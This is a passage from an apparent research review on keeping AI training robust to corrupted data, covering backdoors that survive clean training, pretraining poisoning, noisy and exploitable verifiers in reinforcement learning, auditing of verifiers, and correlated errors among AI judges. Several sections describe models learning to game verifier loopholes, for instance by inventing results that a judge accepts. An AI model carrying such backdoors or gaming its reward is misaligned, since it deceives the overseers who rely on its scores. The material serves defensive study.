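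A simple model shows how a backdoor can survive any amount of clean training. Suppose the assistant gives each payment a score, Σ wⱼxⱼ, where each xⱼ is one feature of the payment and wⱼ is its weight. Let x_m be 1 if the payment carries the saboteur's marker and 0 otherwise. For the usual losses, gradient descent changes each weight by an amount proportional to

(prediction − label) × xⱼ.

In clean payments x_m is always 0, so training on them doesn't change the marker's weight. A neural network uses the same parameters for many inputs, so clean training may weaken the backdoor indirectly, as in the invented table. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also weakens it. But if each step removes 0.01% of a weight, halving it takes about 6,900 steps.

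Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, found a similar pattern in a linear regression. The parameter change needed to remove the poison was almost at right angles to the change the clean examples produced. They suggest that removing the poison's effects requires updates that use the poisoned examples.

A behaviour that has disappeared may also return. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the first stage of fine-tuning, and clean training on human preferences in the next stage reduced its effect to almost nothing. But if the later stage was also corrupted, the backdoor returned, even at doses that had little effect on a model without the earlier corruption. They conclude that the clean training "deactivates rather than eliminates" the backdoor. Harmless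 training can also bring back what a developer tried to remove. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), the usual methods for making models forget certain facts reduced their accuracy on those facts to 0%, but most of the models regained some accuracy after further training on 1,000 ordinary instructions.

The recovery test should therefore include a relapse test. Once the copy appears to have recovered, the bank trains both the copy and its twin on the same small amount of new corrupted data. If 30 marked approvals bring the backdoor back in the copy but have no effect on the twin, the copy had not recovered. The bank should also try a round of ordinary training on uncorrupted data, and test both models on questions in formats that resemble the corrupted data.

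### Corruption in pretraining

Quick reversals in fine-tuning are weak evidence about corruption from pretraining, which may be spread throughout a much longer run. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then gave the models the usual chatbot training, first on good answers and then on preferences between answers. Three of the four planted behaviours were still measurable afterwards: writing gibberish, repeating confidential instructions, and favouring certain products or false facts. The last of these needed no trigger, so it could affect any user who asked about the subject. Gibberish persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

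The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests, did not measurably survive. One possible reason is that safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, so it contradicts this behaviour more directly than the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may instead have been too weak to learn it properly. Results also vary across other studies. Souly and colleagues found that later training on good answers reduced the success rate of their backdoors to almost 0%, both in GPT-3.5 Turbo and in Pythia. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a planted behaviour in a 3-billion-parameter model still worked more than half the time after training on 10,000 clean preference examples, which also made the model worse at useful tasks. A recovery test should also measure performance on useful tasks, since a developer could otherwise mistake a general loss of ability for the removal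 of the planted behaviour.

Pretraining may also pull a model back after developers have corrected it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare the datasets a model has learned from to springs in a row, where the larger dataset is the stiffer spring. When further training disturbs the model, their theory predicts that

(size of dataset) × (loss of fit to that dataset)

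is about the same for every dataset. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, the model's fit to the fine-tuning data deteriorates 1,000 times as much. In their experiments, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models with more good training behaved better at first but deteriorated faster. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

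If this theory is right, the effect helps a developer when pretraining was clean and only the fine-tuning was corrupt, and hurts when pretraining was corrupt. That would fit the quick recovery from emergent misalignment, although the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides evidence against a general drift, because its models stayed about as misaligned through further training on 1.86 million harmless conversations. Ji and colleagues used a harsher test, with data that directly opposed the earlier training.

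### Removing known bad data without starting again

If developers know which examples were bad, they can try machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and a small language model. They gave each method the full list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing time used for the original training. None removed every kind of poison.

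One of the methods was to continue training on the remaining clean data, so it also serves as a recovery test. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 2.5% of the examples had reduced accuracy to 69.6%. Two passes over the clean data raised it to 83.5%, 3.6 points below the retrained benchmark. Eight more passes only narrowed the gap to 2.6 points. The same method typically failed against poison meant to change the model's answer for particular pictures, even when average accuracy was nearly back to normal.

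Retraining is also an imperfect benchmark if some of the bad data is still in the dataset. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing corrective methods get rapidly worse when developers have identified less than 80% of the bad examples. Whether retraining works depends on how many bad examples remain. Suppose, as before, that 150 planted approvals are enough to create the bank's backdoor. If the bank finds 80% of 300 planted approvals, 60 remain and retraining should work. If it finds 80% of 1,000, the remaining 200 can create the backdoor again.

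In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) describe a newer method that does not need the original data. It uses a small set of similarly corrupted examples to estimate how the corruption changed the model's parameters, then reverses that change. This recovered much of the performance lost to false labels and nearly eliminated backdoors. But the developer needs to know what kind of corruption to imitate, so a bank that has never noticed the marker could not build such a set. Direct changes to the parameters also do not always work. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), no such edit removed the studied model's tendency to broad misalignment.

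### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Recovery also requires that the network can still learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. The tasks did not get harder. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. This decline, called loss of plasticity, differs from forgetting because the network fails to learn new tasks rather than losing its ability to do old ones.

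In a second experiment, they taught a network 100 classes of pictures, five at a time, and compared it at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The older network did better at first but began to fall behind after 40 classes, and was 5% less accurate by the end. The problem can occur even when the task doesn't change. A simulated robot ant improved for about 3 million steps of reinforcement learning, then got worse. By 20 million steps it failed every time, and most of the units in its network had become inactive.

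Fairly simple remedies reduced loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. Penalising large weights often helped, as did adding small random changes to the weights. The most reliable method was continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. Some popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the problem worse.

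Language models can also lose plasticity, as multilingual experiments by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues showed. A recovery test can detect this loss by training the twin and the fresh network on a new kind of payment. If the twin needs more labels than the fresh network to learn it, the twin has lost plasticity even though it never trained on corrupted data.

The timing of the corruption may also affect recovery. A critical period is a stage early in training when bad data does damage that later training cannot fully repair. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) trained image classifiers on blurred pictures first and sharp ones later. If the blur lasted too long, the networks never matched those trained on sharp pictures from the start. Starting with upside-down pictures or swapped labels did not cause this lasting damage. For the bank, this suggests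 that false labels in the first weeks may be easier to repair than a fault that hides details of the payments. A recovery test should apply the same dose of corruption early in some runs and late in others.

### How this compares with convex theory

Christiano expects that continued training will correct neural networks about as well as the regret bound for convex losses predicts. Applied from the moment the corruption stops, the standard proof for gradient descent bounds the average excess loss over the next n clean examples by

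D²/(2sn) + sG²/2,

where D is the distance from the current parameters to the best ones, s is the step size and G is the largest gradient. With the best choice of s, this is DG/√n. The duration of the corruption does not appear in the formula, which depends only on how far the corruption moved the parameters. Halving the average excess should take at most about four times as many examples. The invented curve for ordinary payments has this shape, with an average gap of 3.7 points over the first 1,000 labels and 1.8 over the first 4,000.

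Real networks often recover in a similar way at first, as the reversal of emergent misalignment and the first two passes on CIFAR-10 show. The slow progress on CIFAR-10 after that is harder to interpret, because the experiment used very small steps and repeated the same pictures. It is still a reason not to estimate the full recovery time from a promising start.

Backdoors that survive clean training are consistent with the theory. Training the linear assistant with the marker is a convex problem, yet clean training never removes its backdoor. Regret counts losses only on the inputs that arrive, so a learner can have almost no regret while its backdoor goes untriggered. Once the saboteur starts to use the marker, the outcome again depends on whether the bank can afford the losses until reviewers correct the assistant's mistakes.

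Loss of plasticity directly contradicts the expectation. With a convex loss and a fixed step size, the 2,000th task should be no harder to learn than the first, as long as the parameters start no further from the solution. But ordinary networks did much worse on the 2,000th task than on the first. Christiano's argument therefore holds only with a training method that preserves plasticity or a regular supply of fresh networks.

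The bank can update its existing assistant every night and also train a new network from scratch every week, using all the labels in its log that it still trusts. If the new network does better on ordinary payments or learns a new kind of fraud faster, the bank should switch to it.

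## Testing for errors in the reward signal

The recovery tests used training examples that stayed the same whatever the model did. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own examples and a verifier scores them as right or wrong. If the verifier wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, the model can learn to give that answer more often. An error rate that developers measured before training may therefore soon be out of date.

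### From scores to changes in the model

Suppose the bank also wants its assistant to trace stolen money. The assistant reads the records of a theft and names the account where the money ended up, and a cheaper model serves as the verifier. A widely used training method for such tasks is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break it into four steps:

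1. The model writes several answers to the same question, for instance eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

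If the verifier accepts two of the eight answers, those two each get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### The learning threshold

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. The false positive rate, FP, is the fraction of wrong answers it accepts, and the false negative rate, FN, is the fraction of right answers it rejects. Together they give

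J = 1 − FP − FN.

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It is negative if the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

A right answer earns an average reward of 1 − FN and a wrong one earns FP, so the difference is J. Subtracting the group's average doesn't change this difference, and dividing by the standard deviation σ turns it into J/σ. Let p be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer. For large groups and small steps, Rad and colleagues derive

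dp/dt = −s × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where s is the step size. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, the model only drifts at random, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. The last factor makes learning slow when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Learning never starts if the model cannot find a right answer at all.

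Suppose the bank's verifier has FP = 20% and FN = 10%, so J = 0.7, and the assistant at first names the wrong account in 80 answers out of 100. The verifier accepts 16 of the 80 wrong answers and 18 of the 20 right ones. Nearly half of the rewards go to wrong answers, but the assistant still improves because each right answer is much more likely to be rewarded. By the formula, it at first learns 59% as fast as it would with a perfect verifier, and 70% as fast once half its answers are right. False negatives cause a larger slowdown in the final stage. With a perfect verifier, the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², so reducing it tenfold requires training for about three times as long. With false negatives, it shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so the same reduction requires training for ten times as long.

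Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. Before training, it solved 12.8% of a set of Python problems. They trained it on 10,239 other problems, with unit tests as the verifier, and flipped the tests' verdicts at random. Each result is an average over five runs.

| FP | FN | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
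| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicted. At J = 0.7, the model gained 5.8 points, compared with 8 from clean training. The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because of σ. When 87% of answers are wrong, a verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of answers, while one with only false positives accepts about 74%. Each answer the first verifier accepts therefore stands out from its group, and by the formula the model learns more than twice as fast with that verifier as with the second.

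The theory also predicts that noise only delays learning, so a model trained with a noisy verifier should eventually do as well as one trained with a perfect verifier. The experiment ended after 1,410 steps, too soon to confirm this. The prediction fails if developers add the common penalty for moving away from the starting model (the KL penalty). The model then settles where the effects of the rewards and the penalty balance. Noise weakens the effect of the rewards, so the model settles at a higher error rate, and longer training does not help.

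### How much noise real models tolerate

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for a random fraction of maths questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on a standard test still rose from 5% to a peak of 72%, compared with 76% without flips. At 50%, where J = 0, it failed to learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J = 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, cite this collapse as a limit of the theory. It shows that a positive J does not guarantee success, but it does not cleanly refute the theory, because Lv and colleagues used an older training method than GRPO.

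Wrong answer keys are a harder test than random flips, because the error repeats every time the question comes up. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the correct keys for 2,048 questions with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong keys, most combinations of model and subject did about as well as with correct keys. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% wrong keys. Qwen's results on graph problems and Llama's on maths and science deteriorated once 50% of the keys were wrong.

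Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models had learned before reinforcement learning began. On maths, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong keys, which suggests that it was memorising the keys. Its written reasoning often failed to support its answers, even the correct ones. The team then trained a small Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. After that, the model could learn even when 70% of the keys were wrong.

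Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier claims that models learn as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. They found that training data that was supposed to be entirely wrong contained some correct answers. After they removed the correct answers, models did 8–10% worse on maths than with clean data. In a task of turning questions into database queries, real human errors in the data lowered performance by 5–12%. These losses are compatible with the tolerance that Rahman and colleagues report. Rahman's small Qwen models gained about 30 points on one maths test, so a model could lose several points and still keep most of its gain.

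If the bank calculates J for each question, it can see why wrong keys do harm. A verifier with a wrong key rejects every right answer, so FN = 100% and J = −FP. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish two cases. If the model never gives the answer in the key, no answer earns a reward and the question is only wasted. If it sometimes does, J is negative and training reinforces that wrong answer. The model can still improve overall if what it learns from questions with correct keys carries over to the others.

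Results for Qwen models need particular caution. Gupta and Joshi report that completely random rewards raised one Qwen maths model's score on a popular test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Given the first 60% of each test problem, this model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%, so the Qwen model had probably seen the test before. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. A claim that training tolerates noise is therefore more convincing if the experiments cover another family of models, use a test newer than the model, and include a run with random rewards for comparison.

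### Why scattered flips do more harm than flipped groups

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on programming problems. Each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability that they would reverse the test results for the whole group of answers. When that probability was 20% or lower, the model scored within one percentage point of a model trained on correct results. At 30% it scored about two points lower, and from 40% it did much worse. The evaluation had only 90 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

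Reversing the rewards for individual answers did more damage than reversing them for whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 for individual answers and 0.891 for whole groups, compared with 0.900 without noise. Lv and colleagues had expected individual flips to matter little. The evidence against this expectation is limited because most of these comparisons used only one or two runs per setting, but the arithmetic of GRPO gives a reason for the difference.

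Reversing every verdict in a group changes the sign of each advantage but not its size. If 10% of groups are reversed, the other 90% still push the model in the right direction, so on average 80% of the signal remains after the two are netted. If each verdict instead flips independently with a probability of 10%, a group of eight right answers has a 57% chance of having at least one rejected. When exactly one is rejected, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, although it should have been 0. Reversing the whole group would have given every answer a reward of 0, leaving all the advantages at 0.

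Scattered reward flips also weaken the training signal from rare correct answers. If one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage should be 2.65. If a flip marks one of the wrong answers as right, that answer and the correct one each get an advantage of 1.73.

These results do not justify a 20% error rate in the bank's answer keys. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the errors partly cancelled out over the run. Errors from a wrong key would not cancel out this way, because the key stays the same throughout the run.

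### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

J is a reliable guide only if errors are random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the question or the answer. A model cannot learn to cause random errors, but it can learn to cause a systematic false positive through a loophole, which is a feature that misleads the verifier and that the model can produce.

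The team trained two models, of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimals. Both started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic false negatives had the same effect, even when the verifier rejected every answer in the language the model normally used. The models found ways around the restriction and then learned the arithmetic.

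Systematic false positives had worse effects. When the verifier accepted answers that were only close, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, and progress stalled. Other verifiers accepted any answer containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 64.3% with one such word and 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% for clean training. The model kept doing the arithmetic when it added the first word, but with the second it tended to invent results instead of working them out.

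At the start, an honest attempt earned a reward about a fifth of the time, while an answer with the loophole always earned one. Training therefore favoured the loophole even if few answers contained it. If 5% of wrong answers contain a loophole and the verifier is otherwise perfect, J is 0.95, which seems excellent. Once every answer contains the loophole, the false positive rate is 100% and J is zero.

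Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome from two measurements. One is how often the feature appears before training. The other is its conditional advantage,

C = average of A* over the answers that contain the feature,

where A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give. If C is negative, answers with the feature are worse than average. Common features with a negative C led to collapse, and common ones with a positive C usually to a plateau. Rare features with a positive C could also spread, because training on correct answers made them more common. Rare features with a negative C faded away. A lower initial error rate was no protection. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but the models ended up worse.

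The same distinction explains most of the apparent contradictions Gupta and Joshi found in the literature. Studies that flipped rewards at random mostly found slower learning, while those with exploitable false positives found plateaus or collapse. In one study of the second kind, 5 of 10 training runs against a model-based judge collapsed. False positives don't cause a plateau or collapse if the model doesn't learn to produce them. In a study of faulty programming tests, false positives raised the training reward by more than 8 points, but they did not become more common over 800 steps and left real accuracy unchanged.

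The type of verifier partly indicates which errors to expect. Programs that compare an answer with a key err mostly by rejecting right answers, while language models acting as judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. On one set of maths problems, the review reports FP = 0 and FN = 10.4% for a rule-based checker, so J is about 0.90. A language model had FP = 33.6% and FN = 16.2%, so J is about 0.50. The bank's verifier is a language model, so false positives are the greater danger.

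### Flipped human preferences

When no verifier can say whether an answer is right, developers often rely on human feedback instead. From people's comparisons of answers they train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If people prefer A 90% of the time, the gap between the scores is ln 9, or about 2.2. If a fraction η of the comparisons flip at random, the formula for random label noise applies, and the preference rate in the data becomes η + (1 − 2η)P, where P is the true rate. With η = 10%, the 90% becomes 82% and the gap shrinks to 1.5. The better answer keeps the higher score as long as η is below one half, but large gaps shrink more than small ones. The gap for a severe fault that 99% of people would reject falls from 4.6 to 2.1, while the gap for a minor merit that 60% would prefer falls from 0.41 to 0.32. If scores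 add up, it would take twelve minor merits to outweigh the severe fault with clean data, but only seven with the flipped comparisons.

Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model. It uses the same formula but replaces r with β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀(y) is that probability before this training, and β is a constant. Flipped comparisons therefore distort the model itself. Most pairs of answers appear in the data only once, so a flipped comparison is usually not offset by a correct comparison of the same pair. A large model can memorise the flipped comparison and become more likely to give the worse answer.

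Lv and colleagues tested how less accurate reward models affect training, using a set of open-ended questions. A model trained with an 85% accurate reward model beat one trained with a 75% accurate reward model by only 4 percentage points. With a 65% accurate reward model, the results were much worse. A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, collapsed when trained with ordinary reward models. The pattern of errors also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study in which preference errors that depended on features of the behaviour seriously degraded a leading noise-resistant method in some settings. A method with no special protection often did better.

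### What rewards alone cannot reveal

No learner can discover from the rewards alone that they are corrupt. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for an agent that moves between states and observes a reward in each, with no assumption about how the observed reward relates to the true one. Every possible world then has a mirror world, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent must behave the same way in both worlds, so its true rewards in the two add up to the number of steps. For example, if it earns 90 over 100 steps in one world, it earns 10 in the other. Any agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

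For example, if the bank has right and wrong answers swapped, a verifier that appears to have J = 0.7 actually has J = −0.7, but it gives the same scores as it would if the answers were labeled correctly.

Everitt and colleagues therefore add assumptions, for example that some states are certainly free of corruption and that at most a given number of the others are corrupt. Even then, an agent that tries to allow for corruption can do almost as badly as possible. The paper proposes two remedies. The agent can get information about a state's reward from somewhere other than that state, or it can choose at random among many options that look good instead of taking the one with the highest observed reward. Random choice helps if truly good states far outnumber corrupt ones.

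### Corrections and what they assume

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes a method that estimates the verifier's error rates and corrects the training step. It adapts an idea from the theory of label noise, which is to replace each reward r with

(r − FP)/J.

The average reward is then 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. With the bank's verifier, an accepted answer would get a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one −0.29. But GRPO's normalisation cancels any such rescaling, so the correction has to come after normalisation, as Gupta and Joshi note.

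This method assumes one error rate for all right answers and another for all wrong answers. It also magnifies random fluctuations when J is small. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on maths when developers estimated the rates from a labelled sample. A related correction failed when wrong answer keys matched the model's own errors, even with the true error rates. Nobody has tested either method against a false positive that the model can exploit.

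Online label refinement, the method of Yang and colleagues, corrects the answer keys during training. It replaces a key with the model's most common answer if that answer has become more frequent over time and was the most common one in most earlier rounds. With half the keys replaced by answers the model would never give, the method raised the average score on six maths tests from 36.1% to 44.9%. Across noise levels from 10% to 90%, the average gain was between 3.6 and 3.9 points.

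The supporting theory assumes that when a question's key is wrong, the model is initially more likely to give the right answer than the one in the key. It also assumes that learning from correct keys helps on the other questions. If the assistant consistently names the wrong account for one kind of theft, refinement could replace correct keys with that wrong account.

For human preferences, developers can use a robust loss. Let L be the usual loss on a comparison and L′ the loss if the comparison were the other way round. The corrected loss is

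((1 − η)L − ηL′)/(1 − 2η),

which equals the clean loss on average. With η = 10%, this is 1.125L − 0.125L′. It assumes that every comparison is equally likely to be flipped and that developers know the rate. It does not help if most raters share a bias. For a pair that appears only once, the corrected loss also keeps falling as the model pushes the two answers further apart, so developers have to limit how far they can go. A gentler version, (1 − η)L + ηL′, stops at odds of 9 to 1 for such a pair when η = 10%. It prevents overconfidence but doesn't remove the bias.

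If the bank can obtain some perfectly reliable verdicts, it can also use them directly in training. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier in one step out of ten, the runs that had stalled mostly recovered, though they were still slow. They needed it in every second step to prevent a collapse. In most cases the models kept using the loophole but combined it with correct work.

### Auditing the verifier during training

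An audit before training is not enough. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of a verifier that worked without an answer key. As the models that wrote the answers got stronger, its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. That test did not involve training, but the arithmetic experiments show that the rate can rise just as far within 50 steps. The bank should therefore audit the assistant's current answers, as follows:

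1. Have experts judge the answers without seeing the verifier's verdicts, and never use their judgments as rewards. If single reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, about ten of every 200 wrong answers will look right by accident, so three reviewers should vote on each answer.
2. Every ten steps, check 50 answers that the verifier accepted. If the share of wrong ones jumps, or the verifier suddenly accepts many more answers, do a full audit at once. Do one at the start and end of training in any case.
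3. For a full audit, draw 200 accepted and 200 rejected answers at random. Weight the results by the shares of answers that the verifier accepts and rejects, then calculate FP, FN and J.
4. Repeat the calculation for each kind of question. In the test without an answer key, the verifier rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest.
5. Look for features that the false positives share. For each one, measure how often it appears and whether answers that contain it are better or worse than average.
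6. Compare the experts' figure for overall accuracy with the verifier's.

Here are two full audits with invented numbers.

| | Step 10 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the verifier accepts | 60% | 90% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 15% | 50% |
| Rejected answers that are right | 10% | 5% |
| FP | 20% | 83% |
| FN | 7% | 1% |
| J | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| All answers that are right | 55% | 45.5% |

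The assistant's verifier scores have risen greatly, but the experts find that it has become worse. J is still positive at step 50, so a bank that checked only its sign would continue training. The bank should instead return to the version saved at step 10, close the loophole and resume training.

The audits have to continue after the repair, because the assistant may find another loophole. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers retrained judges to resist the loopholes they had found, which prevented the earlier collapses. A new search still found loopholes that made the retrained judges accept between 9% and 31% of wrong answers.

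## What safe training schemes require of the learner

The bank's theft-tracing assistant learns from the verdicts of a verifier model, so each wrong verdict becomes corrupted training data. Many proposals for training AI systems safely have the same structure, because they concern work that people cannot check unaided. Models grade, criticise or break down other models' work, and a person judges only a small part of it.

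The research group FAR.AI calls the assisting models "helpers" in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It rated the risk of exploitation as high when a helper's verdicts serve as rewards, because training then favours anything that fools the helper, and as lower when the helper only audits a model. These ratings are subjective, but FAR.AI had evidence that even very strong systems have exploitable faults. Its researchers trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

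### How one wrong answer spreads

Christiano's prime-counting example shows how easily an answer can go wrong when it depends on many smaller ones. The overseer asks whether the number of primes from 1 to 8,000 is odd or even, and rewards the answer if it is consistent with the answers for the two halves of the range. The overseer then picks one half at random and tests it the same way, repeating this until, after about 13 halvings, a single number is left for a person to check.

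There are 1,007 primes from 1 to 8,000, so the right answer is "odd". Suppose the system has one false belief, that 1 is prime. It counts 1,008 and answers "even". It is also wrong about 1 to 4,000, 1 to 2,000 and every other range that starts at 1, so its answers are consistent with each other and pass every test except a check on the number 1. Random halving reaches that number about once in 8,000 tries. Until then, the overseer rewards a wrong answer every time, so a learner that needs only one correction can give about 8,000 wrong answers before getting it.

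Small independent risks also add up. Suppose the assistant traces stolen money by answering 128 smaller questions, one for each account on the route, and gets each one wrong 1% of the time. The chance that all 128 answers are right is 0.99^128, or 28%, so the chance of at least one error is 72%. To reduce that to 1%, the assistant would have to get no more than about one answer in 12,700 wrong.

The effect of a single error depends on how the scheme combines the answers. One false link can lead the whole trace to an innocent customer's account, while one bad estimate would hardly change the bank's average of 128 estimates.

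### When voting helps

If the bank asks three copies of the assistant each question and takes the majority answer, the error rate per question falls from 1% to 0.03%. The chance of an error somewhere in the trace falls from 72% to under 4%, or to about 0.13% with five copies. These figures assume the copies err independently.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes more than a million moves. They gave each move to a separate call of a language model and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability p and has a single rival, it wins with probability

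1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 99%, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, and a lead of four leaves about one per 100 million. The researchers also discarded badly formatted answers because they took bad formatting as a sign that the reasoning might be faulty too. Their system completed the puzzle without any errors.

The puzzle suits this method because its steps are known in advance. For voting to work, the right answer to each step must also be more likely than any particular wrong one. Where it is not, extra votes make a wrong answer more likely to win. If every copy answers that 1 is prime, a vote among a thousand copies will give the same wrong answer. If all copies of the assistant fail together on just 0.1% of questions, a tenth of its usual error rate, then a trace of 128 steps has a 12% chance of an error no matter how many copies vote.

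### Different models share errors too

Replacing the copies with different models would solve this problem if the models made different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

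k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Across three datasets, the panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what independent judges would have achieved, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

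*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports a similar result on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models share more of their errors, so improving the helpers may make their errors less independent.

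Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the bank uses two models that each miss 10% of thefts. If their errors were independent, 1% of thefts would get past both. In one set of measurements, Gorbett and colleagues found an average ρ of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those values, 4.2% and 3.3% of thefts would get past both models. If the bank stayed within one family but halved each model's miss rate, only 2% would, so it would gain more from accurate models than from varied ones. Consistent with this, pairing models from different families in the actual measurements lowered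 the rate of false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal activity, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check for shared errors that needs no correct labels. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the check misses the error, so its count of shared errors is a minimum.

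### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer by itself, and the improved model answers the easier questions in the next round.

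Without a remedy, errors grow in every round. If each question needs ten sub-answers and the model gets a fraction ε of them wrong, about 10ε of the combined answers will be wrong, and the model trains on these combined answers in the next round. An error rate of one in 10,000 grows to one in ten after three rounds.

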